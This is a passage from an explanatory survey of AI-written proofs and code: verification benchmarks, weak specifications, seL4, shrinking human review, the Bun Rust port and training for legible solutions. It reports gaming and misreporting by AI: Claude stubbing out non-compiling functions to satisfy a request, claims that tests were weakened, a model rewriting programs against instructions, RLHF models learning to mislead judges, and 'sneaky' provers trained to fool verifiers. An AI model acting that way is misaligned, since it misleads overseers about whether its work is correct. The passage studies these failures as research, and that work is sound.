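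*Planning to Hammer* (Zhang, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes Quarry, a system that chooses among several ways to divide a proof in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly known as Coq. An AI model suggests up to eight sets of lemmas, and Rocq rejects any set that wouldn't prove the theorem. Quarry then estimates the difficulty of each remaining lemma from features such as its length and number of assumptions, and chooses the set whose hardest lemma has the lowest estimated difficulty. An automated prover tries to prove each lemma in that set, and Quarry splits any that remain unproved.

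The hardest lemma matters most because a proof with one missing lemma is incomplete, however easy the others are. Within ten minutes per theorem, Quarry proved 55%, 52% and 16% of the theorems in three collections, compared with 48%, 39% and 3% for the best competing system. Without the difficulty ranking, it proved 51%, 49% and 12%, so most of Quarry's success doesn't depend on the ranking. When the ranking used average instead of maximum difficulty, Quarry did slightly worse than with no ranking on two collections and equally well on the other.

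*Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) presents CoCo-Prover, a system that keeps a graph linking each lemma to the results that use it. If several unproved goals need the same fact, the system can prove it once as a shared lemma. If a lemma turns out to be false, the system discards only the work that depended on it.

The graph seems to help most with large programs. On tasks drawn from whole code repositories, CoCo-Prover solved up to 26 of 43, while general coding agents using the same AI models solved at most three. It also solved all 30 smaller tasks. Without the part that proposes lemmas, it solved 27 of those, and the cost rose by 42%.

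These lemmas suit the software that proves them. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) examines 69 proofs that use automatically discovered lemmas. In 61 of the proofs, the lemmas connect a verification tool's representation of the program to what the program means. Such a lemma may be essential to the proof, but a reader who doesn't know the tool would learn little from it.

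### How often do AI systems succeed?

Success rates depend heavily on whether the AI system has to write only the proof, the proof and the code, or the specification as well.

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine AI models formal specifications and asked for both code and proofs. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for programs in the language Rust) and 27% in Lean. The best single model for each language solved 68%, 31% and 18%, respectively. The models wrote code easily but struggled with the proofs.

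Proofs are now much less of an obstacle. VeriContest is a collection of 1,007 programming problems with specifications and solutions in Rust. When its developers published it in May 2026, the best model, GPT-5.5, proved 14% of the solutions correct on its first attempt. In October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all the solutions correct, at a median cost of $1.20 per proof.

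This isn't a like-for-like comparison, because Serbanuta and colleagues translated the problems into Lean with their own company's tool, and the model could revise its proofs after Lean rejected them. The translations also needed checking. Tests confirmed 658 of the 1,007 translated specifications, but for most of the others the evidence came from AI review, often of only a sample. Even so, Opus 5.5 did well in the original Verus format, failing on only one of the 50 problems with the longest proofs.

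Results are much worse when AI has to write the specification too. GPT-5.5 wrote acceptable VeriContest specifications 48% of the time and completed the whole task from a description in words only 5% of the time. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system using Claude Opus 4.7 reached 8% on part of the collection.

| Language | What the AI system received | Share solved |
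|---|---|---|
| Dafny, 2025 | Specification | 82% |
| Verus, 2025 | Specification | 44% |
| Lean, 2025 | Specification | 27% |
| Dafny, June 2026 | Specification and code | 93% |
| Lean, whole repositories, October 2026 | Specification and code | 60% |
| Lean, from Rust, October 2026 | Specification and code | 100% |
| Rust through Dafny, November 2026 | Description in words | 8% |

The June result comes from *AxDafny* (2026), whose system verified 725 of 782 existing programs (93%). Claude Opus 4.1 had already verified 89% of the same programs in 2025, so the improvement was small. The last row may understate what is possible now, since models newer than Opus 4.7 are available. The rows use different problems, so the table can't show how much each extra task lowers the success rate.

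### When the specification is wrong

A high success rate can also mean that there was little to prove. Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt an earlier AI system that writes programs in Dafny and then translates them. Dafny accepted 99.1% of its attempts at one set of simple problems, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those programs, Dafny checked that they would finish and that their operations made sense, but not that they returned the right answers. The system had not been instructed to write postconditions, so the mistake is treating Dafny's acceptance as evidence that a program is correct.

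A specification with a postcondition may still rule out very little. In one of Vempaty and colleagues' examples, a function should return the largest number in a list, but its contract only requires the result to be at least 0. The function can return 0 for [5, 3, 7] and pass. Their system requires every program to have a contract that refers to a separate specification, yet 11% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 15% on another. Some of those failures could have causes other than weak specifications, such as faulty tests.

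Bursuc and colleagues also inspected a sample of the programs that AI models had verified. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the originals.

A specification can have a precondition that is too strong and a postcondition that is too weak. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an AI-written example for a function that swaps the case of letters and leaves other characters unchanged. The precondition wrongly excludes characters such as "+", which the function handles correctly. The postcondition covers only lower-case letters and allows any capital as the result, so a function that turned "a" into "Q" would satisfy it.

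AI systems can also copy a program's mistakes into its specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines AI-written specifications that let incorrect programs pass. In two sets of tests with GPT-5.4-mini, the incorrect code had misled the model in 17 and 21 cases, while the specification was merely too weak in 12 and 13. If a sorting function drops repeated entries, a model that reads the code could write a specification that requires dropping them, and a proof would then confirm that the faulty function meets its specification.

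Tests can catch many of these problems, because a verifier at a call uses only the contract. Suppose we add this test to the median program:

```
var b := Sort([7, 1, 5]);
assert b == [1, 5, 7];
```

With the contract "the output is sorted", Dafny can't prove the assertion, even if the body of `Sort` is correct. The test therefore checks the contract instead of the code. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) applied this method to 110 programs, and the tests reliably exposed wrong or incomplete specifications that Dafny had accepted. Readers can judge such tests easily, since each is just an input and the right answer. But a contract can still be wrong for inputs that nobody tested.

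### The seL4 kernel

Most of these programs are short, but people have verified much larger ones. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel. This kind of kernel has nothing to do with the kernel of a proof assistant. It is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed the proof in Isabelle in 2009, after about 20 person-years of work that included building tools. They reported these sizes:

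| Part | Lines |
|---|---|
| C code | 8,700 |
| Assembly code, not verified | 600 |
| Abstract specification | 4,900 |
| Proof, including supporting libraries | about 200,000 |

The seL4 proof shows that the C code can only behave in ways the abstract specification allows. The proof is about 23 times as long as the code, but Isabelle checks it, so a reader who wants to know what seL4 does can read the 4,900 lines of specification instead.

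The 2009 proof assumed that the C compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware worked correctly. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein removed the assumption about the compiler for one type of processor by proving that the compiled program matches the C code. As Fetzer's argument implies, no proof can remove the assumption about the hardware.

seL4 was difficult to divide into independent parts because the kernel's functions share data. Much of the proof therefore consists of invariants about the whole system that every function must preserve. A change inside one function usually took little work to verify again, but a new feature that interacted with many parts could take a lot of work even if it added little code.

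### Is the specification easier to read than the code?

The specification of seL4 is 4,900 lines long, which is still a lot to read. It is more than half as long as the C code, so reading it instead of the code shortens the reading by less than half. The specification is probably also clearer, since it leaves out many details of how the kernel stores its data.

A specification tends to be much shorter than the program when a right answer is easier to recognise than to compute. For example, a sorting function must return the same items it was given and put them in order, whether it is a simple function of ten lines or a fast one of a thousand. A specification can also be a simple, slow program whose answers a complicated, fast one must match.

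When the task is itself a list of rules, the specification may be as long as the code. The specification of a tax calculator, for instance, would have to include all the tax rules and their exceptions. Serbanuta and colleagues give an example from VeriContest, a function that reverses the digits of a number and returns 0 if the result is too large to store. The code removes the last digit, adds it to the result and repeats. The specification does almost the same thing with a recursive definition and is no shorter. Someone who misunderstood how to treat large numbers could easily make the same mistake in both.

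Program specifications also use fewer familiar ideas than most theorems do. Yao and colleagues point out that theorems about programs usually depend on definitions written for the task, while mathematical theorems can use definitions from an existing library. A reader therefore has to learn the new definitions before she can judge the specification.

A long specification can still be useful if people prove short facts about it. Researchers later proved that seL4's abstract specification prevents a program from changing data without permission. Someone who cares only about that property can read its statement and the definitions behind it, and skip details of the specification that don't affect it.

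## Can people review code as fast as AI writes it?

AI has sped up writing code far more than reviewing it. Most AI-written code comes without a proof, so its users depend on tests and human review. A programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before someone merges it into the main program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double their productivity within a year, and chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure.

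By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and AI wrote about 90% of them. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. He et al. attribute only part of the increase to AI. Their main estimate is that AI raised a given developer's output by 46%, but they are surer that it raised output than they are of how much.

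### How the company kept up

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The company made up most of the difference with AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who left a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
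| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the change. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 a year later. If we apply the shares in the table, people commented on 39 of the original 100 and about 65 of the 310, so they reviewed more. But the number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while giving twice as many silent approvals, which suggests that the extra reviews were quick, although a silent approval can also follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

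The average developer changed 5,246 lines of code a month in early 2025 and 12,505 in April 2026. Reading carefully at 300 lines an hour, a colleague would need about 17 hours for the first amount and 42 hours, over a quarter of a working month, for the second.

Public projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI had a human reviewer other than the author, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific users of AI may account for it. In another open-source sample, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without explicit review.

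### What a flat revert rate shows

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. We might expect that share to have risen if less reading had let many more mistakes through. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed fairly steady, falling from 91% to 85%.

The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because more lenient reviewers can approve worse code at the same rate. The revert rate is better evidence, but even if it stays flat, total failures can rise as the number of pull requests grows. At a 2% revert rate, 100 pull requests include two reverts and 310 include about six. The revert rate also leaves out problems that nobody notices or that people fix without undoing the change.

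He and colleagues therefore also looked for repairs. In the week after an AI-written change was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. These authors were busier in general, and the difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance.

This is reasonable evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It doesn't cover defects that nobody has noticed, failures in use, or code that slowly becomes harder to change. We also can't tell from it whether the code was good because the AI reviewers caught mistakes or because there were few to catch.

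He and colleagues call their results an upper envelope, because few companies have such favourable conditions. The company they studied was young and keen on AI, and it did not limit what each developer could spend on AI tools. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code created since 2022. In older code the increase was about 12% and could have been due to chance. A company that mostly maintains old software should expect a smaller gain.

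### Would smaller changes help?

The best-known study of how the size of a change affects review was published in 2006 by SmartBear, which sold the review software. It covered about 2,500 reviews at Cisco. Reviewers found fewer defects per line in larger changes, and usually did worse than average when they read faster than 450 lines an hour. SmartBear advised reviewing at most 400 lines at a time. But this wasn't an experiment, and large changes may contain more routine code with fewer defects to find.

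At the company in the 2026 study, the median AI-written pull request had 66 lines, well below that limit. The company's reviewers had too many changes to read, and splitting them further would not have reduced the total number of lines.

Splitting a change might help more when an AI system delivers thousands of lines at once. A tool could present the code in parts, with the interfaces first and then the code that uses them. In 2015 researchers at Microsoft built ClusterChanges, which groups the related edits in a large change. Developers mostly agreed with its groupings, but that doesn't show the groupings helped them find more defects. In the controlled experiment on splitting a change in two, reviewers raised fewer false alarms but found no more defects.

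A tool can find good places to split a program only if the program's parts are reasonably independent, and studies disagree about how AI affects this. GitClear, which sells code-analysis software, reported in 2025 that copied lines had risen from 8.3% of changed lines in 2021 to 12.3% in 2024. It didn't know which lines AI had written, so its data show only that the rise coincided with the spread of AI tools. A study by He and others found that open-source projects that adopted the AI editor Cursor sped up in the short term but became more complex in the long term. In a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues, however, developers had no more trouble changing code others had written with AI than code written without it. These results may be compatible, because a short experiment could miss complexity that builds up across a project over months.

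AI reviewers save people time only if people can rely on them, and researchers are only beginning to evaluate them, as He and colleagues note. At their company, AI-written changes still took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge, after adjusting for size, author and month.

### Porting Bun

Other checks can sometimes replace most of the reading. Bun is a widely used set of tools for running and testing JavaScript programs, and its developers originally wrote most of it in the language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, had Claude translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. He was the only engineer supervising up to 64 copies of Claude. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns both Bun and Claude, and much of what follows is his own account.

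The change added about a million lines. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 3,400 hours to read them, or 20 months of full-time work. Sumner read many of them himself, comparing the Zig and Rust versions side by side, but he relied mainly on other checks:

- **A translation guide.** Sumner and Claude first agreed on how to translate common patterns, and he tried the method on three of the 1,448 files.
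- **AI reviewers.** At least two copies of Claude checked each change. They didn't see the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and their only job was to find faults.
- **The compiler.** Rust's compiler rejects many mistakes in handling memory that Zig's accepts. At one stage it reported about 16,000 errors of all kinds, and Claude fixed them.
- **The test suite.** Bun had to pass its existing tests on six platforms. On one of them, the suite had 60,624 tests that made nearly 1.4 million separate checks.

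These checks caught different mistakes. In one case, the new code compiled but freed memory that another library was still using, and an AI reviewer noticed the fault. Sumner also had to watch the process. When he asked for code that compiled, Claude began replacing functions that didn't compile with empty stand-ins, so he had to change its instructions.

All this was possible because Bun already existed, and the old program and its tests largely served as a specification. Reviewers could check each new file against the old one without having to decide what Bun should do. The tests were written in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript, and ran on Bun as a user's program would, so they worked equally well whatever language Bun itself was written in.

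The port also kept the code familiar to Bun's developers. Claude preserved the original structure and translated the code almost line by line. Sumner says that anyone who understands the Zig version therefore understands the Rust one. A redesigned version might have passed the same tests while leaving the team with a million unfamiliar lines.

### What the checks missed

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, which are things that worked before the port and failed after it. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Here is one, in simplified form:

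```
// Zig
assert(insertStale(file) == expected);

// Rust
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected);
```

Both lines add a file to a list and check the result. The Zig line always adds the file, but the Rust line does so only in the debug version that programmers use during development. The Rust compiler omits the whole line from the release version that users get, so reloading a web page after an edit failed there in some projects. A reader comparing the two lines would have had to know this difference between the languages to notice the bug.

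Another regression was easier to see. Claude had written 64 where the original had 2,048, with a comment marking the number as temporary. This lowered the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. A test would have needed a huge project to expose the mistake, but a person who read the comment could have caught it.

Tests also can't protect behaviour they don't cover, and they may accept a bug already in the original. Their value depends on nobody weakening them. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports critics' complaints that some tests were changed so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says that no tests were skipped or deleted, but that doesn't rule out weakened tests.

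The count of 19 is also early. The first stable release of the Rust version came out on 20 August (Willison, 2026), so most users hadn't tried it when Sumner gave that figure. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) lists 166 more fixed issues by 10 October, but that total doesn't show how many came from the port.

New features are harder to check than the port was, because there is no Zig version to compare them with. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, a critical post from shortly before the August release, Bun user Piirainen counts 15,800 commits (saved changes) by Bun's bot in a month, against 790 by Sumner. More than 5,000 pull requests were open. Bun's developers now have the same problem as the company with too few reviewers.

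### A budget for 10,000 lines

Suppose an AI system writes a 10,000-line change, and a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour. Suppose also that the interfaces make up 500 lines, and the modules where a mistake would do the most harm, such as those that handle passwords or payments, make up another 1,500.

| What the reviewer reads | Lines | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 33 |
| Interfaces and high-risk modules | 2,000 | 7 |
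| Interfaces only | 500 | 2 |

Reading only the interfaces and high-risk modules saves 80% of the time, but the number of defects missed depends on where they are. Suppose the change contains 20 defects and a reviewer notices half of those in the code she reads. If she reads everything, she finds about ten. If she reads only the 2,000 selected lines, she finds about five when half of the defects are in those lines, and about two when the defects are spread evenly through the change.

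This choice leaves 8,000 lines that nobody has read. The reviewer knows what the other modules are supposed to do, but not whether they do it. Machine-checked contracts could establish that they do, and tests can check their behavior on particular inputs. The unread code may also have effects that aren't listed in its interfaces, such as changing shared data or sending information over the network. Nobody learns how the code works, which matters when someone later has to change it.

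Bun shows how hard it can be to choose which lines to review. Rust programmers have to mark code as "unsafe" if it uses operations whose memory safety the compiler can't guarantee, so reviewers can look for one kind of risk in the marked code. In July, about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust were in unsafe blocks. Reading those would take 90 hours at 300 lines an hour, compared with 2,600 hours for all the Rust code. But Sumner describes four of the regressions in detail, and none of the faulty Rust code he shows is in an unsafe block. A reviewer who read only the unsafe code would probably have missed all four.

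## Can a model be trained to write solutions people can check?

Developers can try to train AI systems through reinforcement learning to write solutions that are easier to check. A model attempts many problems, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earn high rewards more likely. The two usual rewards are for correct answers and for human approval, and neither measures how easily a reader can tell whether a solution is correct.

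### Rewarding correct answers

If the training reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise, a clear solution and an unreadable one with the same answer get the same reward, so the reward does not favour the clear one. If a confusing habit makes right answers slightly more likely, training will reinforce it.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained on grade-school maths problems. During training, its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each question in several ways. Later they became largely unintelligible, though they still reached the right answers. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many mistakes on these as on solutions from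 before the training.

Something similar can happen with programs. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to fix bugs and rewarded it when the fixed program passed its tests. The model learned to rewrite programs from scratch, against its instructions. A reviewer would then have to read a new program instead of comparing a few changed lines.

### Rewarding human approval

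People may prefer clear solutions, but they also approve some wrong ones. Suppose a model is right half the time, and people approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. They approve 60% of its answers overall. The model can raise this to 70% in either of two ways:

- It can be right 75% of the time.
- It can stay right half the time but get 60% of its wrong answers approved.

Both earn the same reward. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested which of these happens in practice. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Because asking people about every attempt is too expensive, developers usually train a reward model to predict what people would say. Wen and colleagues trained small language models on two tasks:

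- **Reading.** The model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One reward model imitated people's judgments of such arguments. Another imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two chatbots.
- **Programming.** The model wrote Python programs to solve set problems. It earned a reward for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

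Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The students could run the programs. None of the judges knew whether an answer came from before or after the training.

| Task and reward | All judgments that were mistaken, before and after training | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
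| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance. The students spent slightly longer on programs written after training, so carelessness doesn't explain the result for programs.

After training, the incorrect programs also had fewer helper functions, the small functions that a main program calls, and more complicated loops and branches. For one problem, the model's earlier program had a separate function called `check`, where evaluators could easily find the mistake. Its later program had no helper functions, so evaluators had to rely on tests they wrote themselves. The later program passed all of those tests but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier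 program. This fits the argument for dividing programs, but Wen and colleagues didn't show people the same faulty program with and without helper functions.

### A dispute about the training

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports serious problems with the training. The software had cut the reading passages so short that, in about 87% of cases, the model couldn't have worked out the right answer. The reward models never received the passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding good but couldn't check whether it was true.

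Chandna and his colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, after staying near 50% in the original. They also noticed that the programming model could write at most 384 tokens per program. This limit may have led it to write dense code, which would also explain the missing helper functions.

Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators don't see everything either. That is true of many evaluators, but few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it can't answer. Chandna and colleagues, however, reran only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the tests with people. They also accept that training on human feedback can produce misleading answers. The error rates in the table still show how badly people can judge answers from a model trained to sound right,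 but they are weak evidence about how often ordinary training has this effect.

Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for correct answers instead of for people's approval. Correctness improved, and people's approval of wrong answers rose much less than when approval was rewarded. On the reading task, however, the explanations were often unconvincing, and people tended to say they were unsure whether the answers were correct.

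### Prover–verifier training

Kirchner and colleagues tried to reward correctness and legibility together, using a small model in place of the human reader. They built on a 2021 proposal by Cem Anil and others. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each is to be correct. In the main experiment, the verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training. The method also needs problems with known answers. Each round has three steps:

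1. The verifier studies equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and learns to give the right ones higher scores.
2. The prover practises in two roles, chosen at random. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for right solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. The prover's new solutions join the verifier's study material for the next round.

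A wrong solution that fooled the verifier in one round can help train it in the next. Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. The aim is a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects any wrong solution that a similar prover could write. Kirchner and colleagues proved that the ideal outcome of this game has both properties, but real training only approximates that outcome.

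In OpenAI's example of how the solutions changed, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. Before the training, the model wrote that Shawna was 3² = 9 years old and her father 9 × 5 = 45. A reader has to notice that 3² is right only because Aliya is 3. After five rounds, the model gave each person's age in turn, with the fact it used and the multiplication. This solution was longer, but a reader could check each line against a sentence of the problem.

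### How the reward trades accuracy for legibility

The details of the reward matter. The version that worked best compares each solution's score with the average for the same problem. In the helpful role, a solution that scores above average gains the difference if it is right and loses it if it is wrong. Any solution that scores below average gets −1, even if it is right. Four solutions to one problem might earn these rewards:

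| Solution | Verifier's score, relative to the average | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right and convincing | +2 | +2 |
| Wrong but fairly convincing | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Right but unconvincing | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1.5 | −1 |

In this setup, a correct solution that the verifier can't follow gets a lower reward than a wrong one that the verifier scores slightly higher. Kirchner and colleagues put convincingness ahead of correctness because the reverse order gave worse results in training. However, this order also rewards the model for avoiding methods that work but are hard to explain.

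The model trained to write checkable solutions solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only on correctness (Kim and Lee, 2026, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*). Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. OpenAI describes the same result as keeping half of the improvement that training only on correctness would give.

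### Did people judge the solutions better?

The most useful measure of legibility is how accurately people judge both right and wrong solutions within a time limit. If a test used only right solutions, someone who accepted everything would get a perfect score. With no time limit, people could solve the problems themselves and ignore the written solutions.

Kirchner and colleagues used this measure with 75 people, who saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and had 45 seconds for each. They collected 15,983 judgments. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds of prover–verifier training went on. By the end, they judged its solutions as well as those from before the training, although the model now solved many more problems.

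Whether this is worth the tax depends on how the solutions are used. Suppose people misjudge 15% of the legible solutions and 30% of those from the model trained only on correctness. These rates are illustrative, but they match OpenAI's report of nearly twice as many mistakes. For every 100 problems, we would then get:

| Training | Right solutions written | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted |
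|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 80 | 56 | 6 |
| Prover–verifier | 60 | 51 | 6 |
| Legible, with no tax | 80 | 68 | 3 |

In the first two rows, people accept the same number of wrong solutions, because the legible model makes twice as many errors but people miss half as large a share of them. The calculation probably underestimates how many wrong solutions people would accept from the correctness-only model, since their judgment suffered most on questions the model couldn't reliably solve, where most of its errors would be. Even so, the last row shows that a legible model is much more useful if legibility doesn't reduce its accuracy.

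### From a small model to a person

Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions written for a small verifier model also suited people. Their other experiments suggest that this depends on the verifier's size. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but its solutions were hard to read. When the verifier was ten thousand times smaller, training became unstable and the solutions became nonsense. The method worked with verifiers between those sizes, but Kirchner and colleagues had no way to know the right size in advance.

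They also tried rewarding the prover only for a high score from the verifier. After several rounds, the verifier had become harder to fool, but people judged the solutions no more accurately than before.

People may also be easier to fool than the verifier. In a pilot study, ten judges became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions from round to round. Unlike the verifier, the judges had not been trained on earlier wrong solutions. The pilot was flawed because the judges saw the rounds in order over a month and may have learned or grown tired. The larger study shows that people can spot a helpful model's accidental errors, but it didn't include sneaky solutions, so it didn't test whether people can spot errors in solutions written to deceive them.

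Grade-school problems are also an unusually favourable test. Every judge knew the concepts, and many could have worked out the age of Shawna's father in 45 seconds without reading a solution. A reader of a research proof can't do that, and she may not know the concepts. A small model might know the relevant definitions from its training data and accept a proof that she can't follow.

### Separating the solver from the writer

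Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model find a solution and another rewrite it for readers. Kim and Lee tested this idea on grade-school maths. They trained a solver to get right answers and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, learned to rewrite the solver's solutions. In its faithful role, it had to keep the solver's answer and make the solution convincing to a verifier. In its sneaky role, it had to argue for a wrong answer.

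The solver answered 57.0% of the test problems correctly, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. An ordinary prover–verifier model in the same experiment scored 22.3%. Kim and Lee think the low score may be partly because the model had to write its solution without working through the problem first.

Almost no accuracy is lost here because the translator keeps the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. But it also keeps the wrong answers, which are about 43% of the total. Rewriting a wrong solution helps a reader only if it makes the mistakes easier to see. Kim and Lee noticed that the solutions became shorter and better organised, but they didn't ask people to judge them.

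A research proof has no short final answer to compare, so developers would need another way to confirm that the translator had not changed the theorem. The translated proof could still use a different argument, as long as people checked that argument.

### Rewarding solutions that look like a person's

Damani and colleagues used examples of human work instead of a verifier. They trained one model to fix bugs and, at the same time, a second model to tell its fixes from ones written by people. A fix that failed its tests got no reward. The reward for a fix that passed was the second model's estimate of the probability that a person had written it, so a correct fix might get 0.8 if it looked human and 0.1 if it didn't.

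This training raised the share of correct fixes from 50% to 65%, about the same share as training on correctness alone, while keeping the changes close in size to those people make. On this task, there was no sign that keeping changes to that size made fixes less likely to be correct. Small changes leave reviewers less to read, but Damani and colleagues measured only the size of the changes, not whether reviewers judged them more accurately. The 35% of fixes that were wrong may also have looked like a person's work, which could make reviewers too trusting.

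Both of these 2026 studies used models with about seven billion parameters on fairly simple problems. They show that the tax isn't inevitable, but they don't show what would happen with current models on research mathematics.

Developers could also reward a model directly for dividing its solutions into parts, as ByteDance did when it required at least three lemmas in Seed-Prover 1.5's outlines. But a model can meet such a target without helping readers, for instance by splitting an obvious step into three trivial lemmas, or a program into twenty functions that make sense only together. Rewarding divisions that help people judge a solution accurately would avoid this, but people can't judge every attempt in training, so developers would need a model to stand in for readers and would have to keep checking its scores against real readers' judgments.

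## Can every part pass inspection while the whole is wrong?

A reviewer can read every part of a program, find no mistake, and still approve a program that fails. Sometimes each part is sound but the parts interact badly. Other times one part is wrong, but the program has so many plausible parts that nobody can find the mistake.

### Two routines that block each other

Suppose a program moves money between accounts A and B. A routine locks an account before changing it, and any other routine that needs the same account has to wait.

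```
pay:                     refund:
  lock(A)                  lock(B)
  lock(B)                  lock(A)
  move $10 from A to B     move $10 from B to A
  unlock(A), unlock(B)     unlock(A), unlock(B)
```

Each routine is correct by itself. It moves the money, keeps the total unchanged and releases both locks. But if the two run at the same time, this can happen:

1. `pay` takes lock A.
2. `refund` takes lock B.
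3. `pay` waits for lock B, which `refund` holds.
4. `refund` waits for lock A, which `pay` holds.

Neither routine can continue, a situation programmers call a deadlock. Yet neither breaks its contract, because a Hoare triple requires the postcondition to hold only if the code finishes.

Tests can miss the fault too. Suppose each routine runs once a second, at a random moment, and takes its second lock a microsecond after its first. The routines deadlock only if they start within a microsecond of each other, and the chance of that is about 2 in a million each second. A ten-minute test would miss the fault 99.9% of the time, but a program that ran continuously would deadlock after about six days on average.

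A lemma stays true whatever else the proof contains, but routines that share data or locks can affect each other, so the program needs a rule that covers all of them. For locks, the usual rule is to number them and let a routine request a lock only if its number is higher than any the routine already holds. Routines then can't get stuck in a circle, each waiting for a lock that the next one holds. Each would be waiting for a lock with a higher number than any it held, so following the circle back to the start would require a lock's number to be higher than itself.

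The rule protects the whole program, but a reviewer can check it one function at a time. If the rule puts lock A before lock B, `refund` breaks it and has to take lock A first. Contracts must also list the locks each function takes. Otherwise, a reader of `refund` wouldn't know that a library function it calls takes lock A internally.

### Time, memory and secrets

Most contracts describe a function's result but seldom cover how long the function takes, how much memory it uses or what an outsider can learn from it. Ten modules may each answer within 0.2 seconds, but a customer who needs all ten in turn could wait two seconds. Two modules that each need 600 megabytes won't both fit on a machine with 1,000 megabytes of memory.

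Designers can put a limit in each contract and check that the limits add up to an acceptable total. For time limits, this works only if each module gets a guaranteed share of the processor, because a module's speed also depends on what else is running.

Security is harder to check one module at a time. Suppose one module publishes the average salary of a company's ten employees, and another publishes the average for everyone except the director. Neither average alone reveals anyone's salary. But if the averages are $50,000 and $45,000, anyone can subtract the second salary total, $405,000, from the first, $500,000, and learn that the director earns $95,000. What a new figure reveals depends on what outsiders already know. The company could send every figure through one module that records earlier ones, which would give a reviewer a single place to check.

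An invariant about the whole system, like those in the seL4 proof, lets people check functions one at a time even if the functions share data, but somebody has to think of the invariant first.

### Debates about physics

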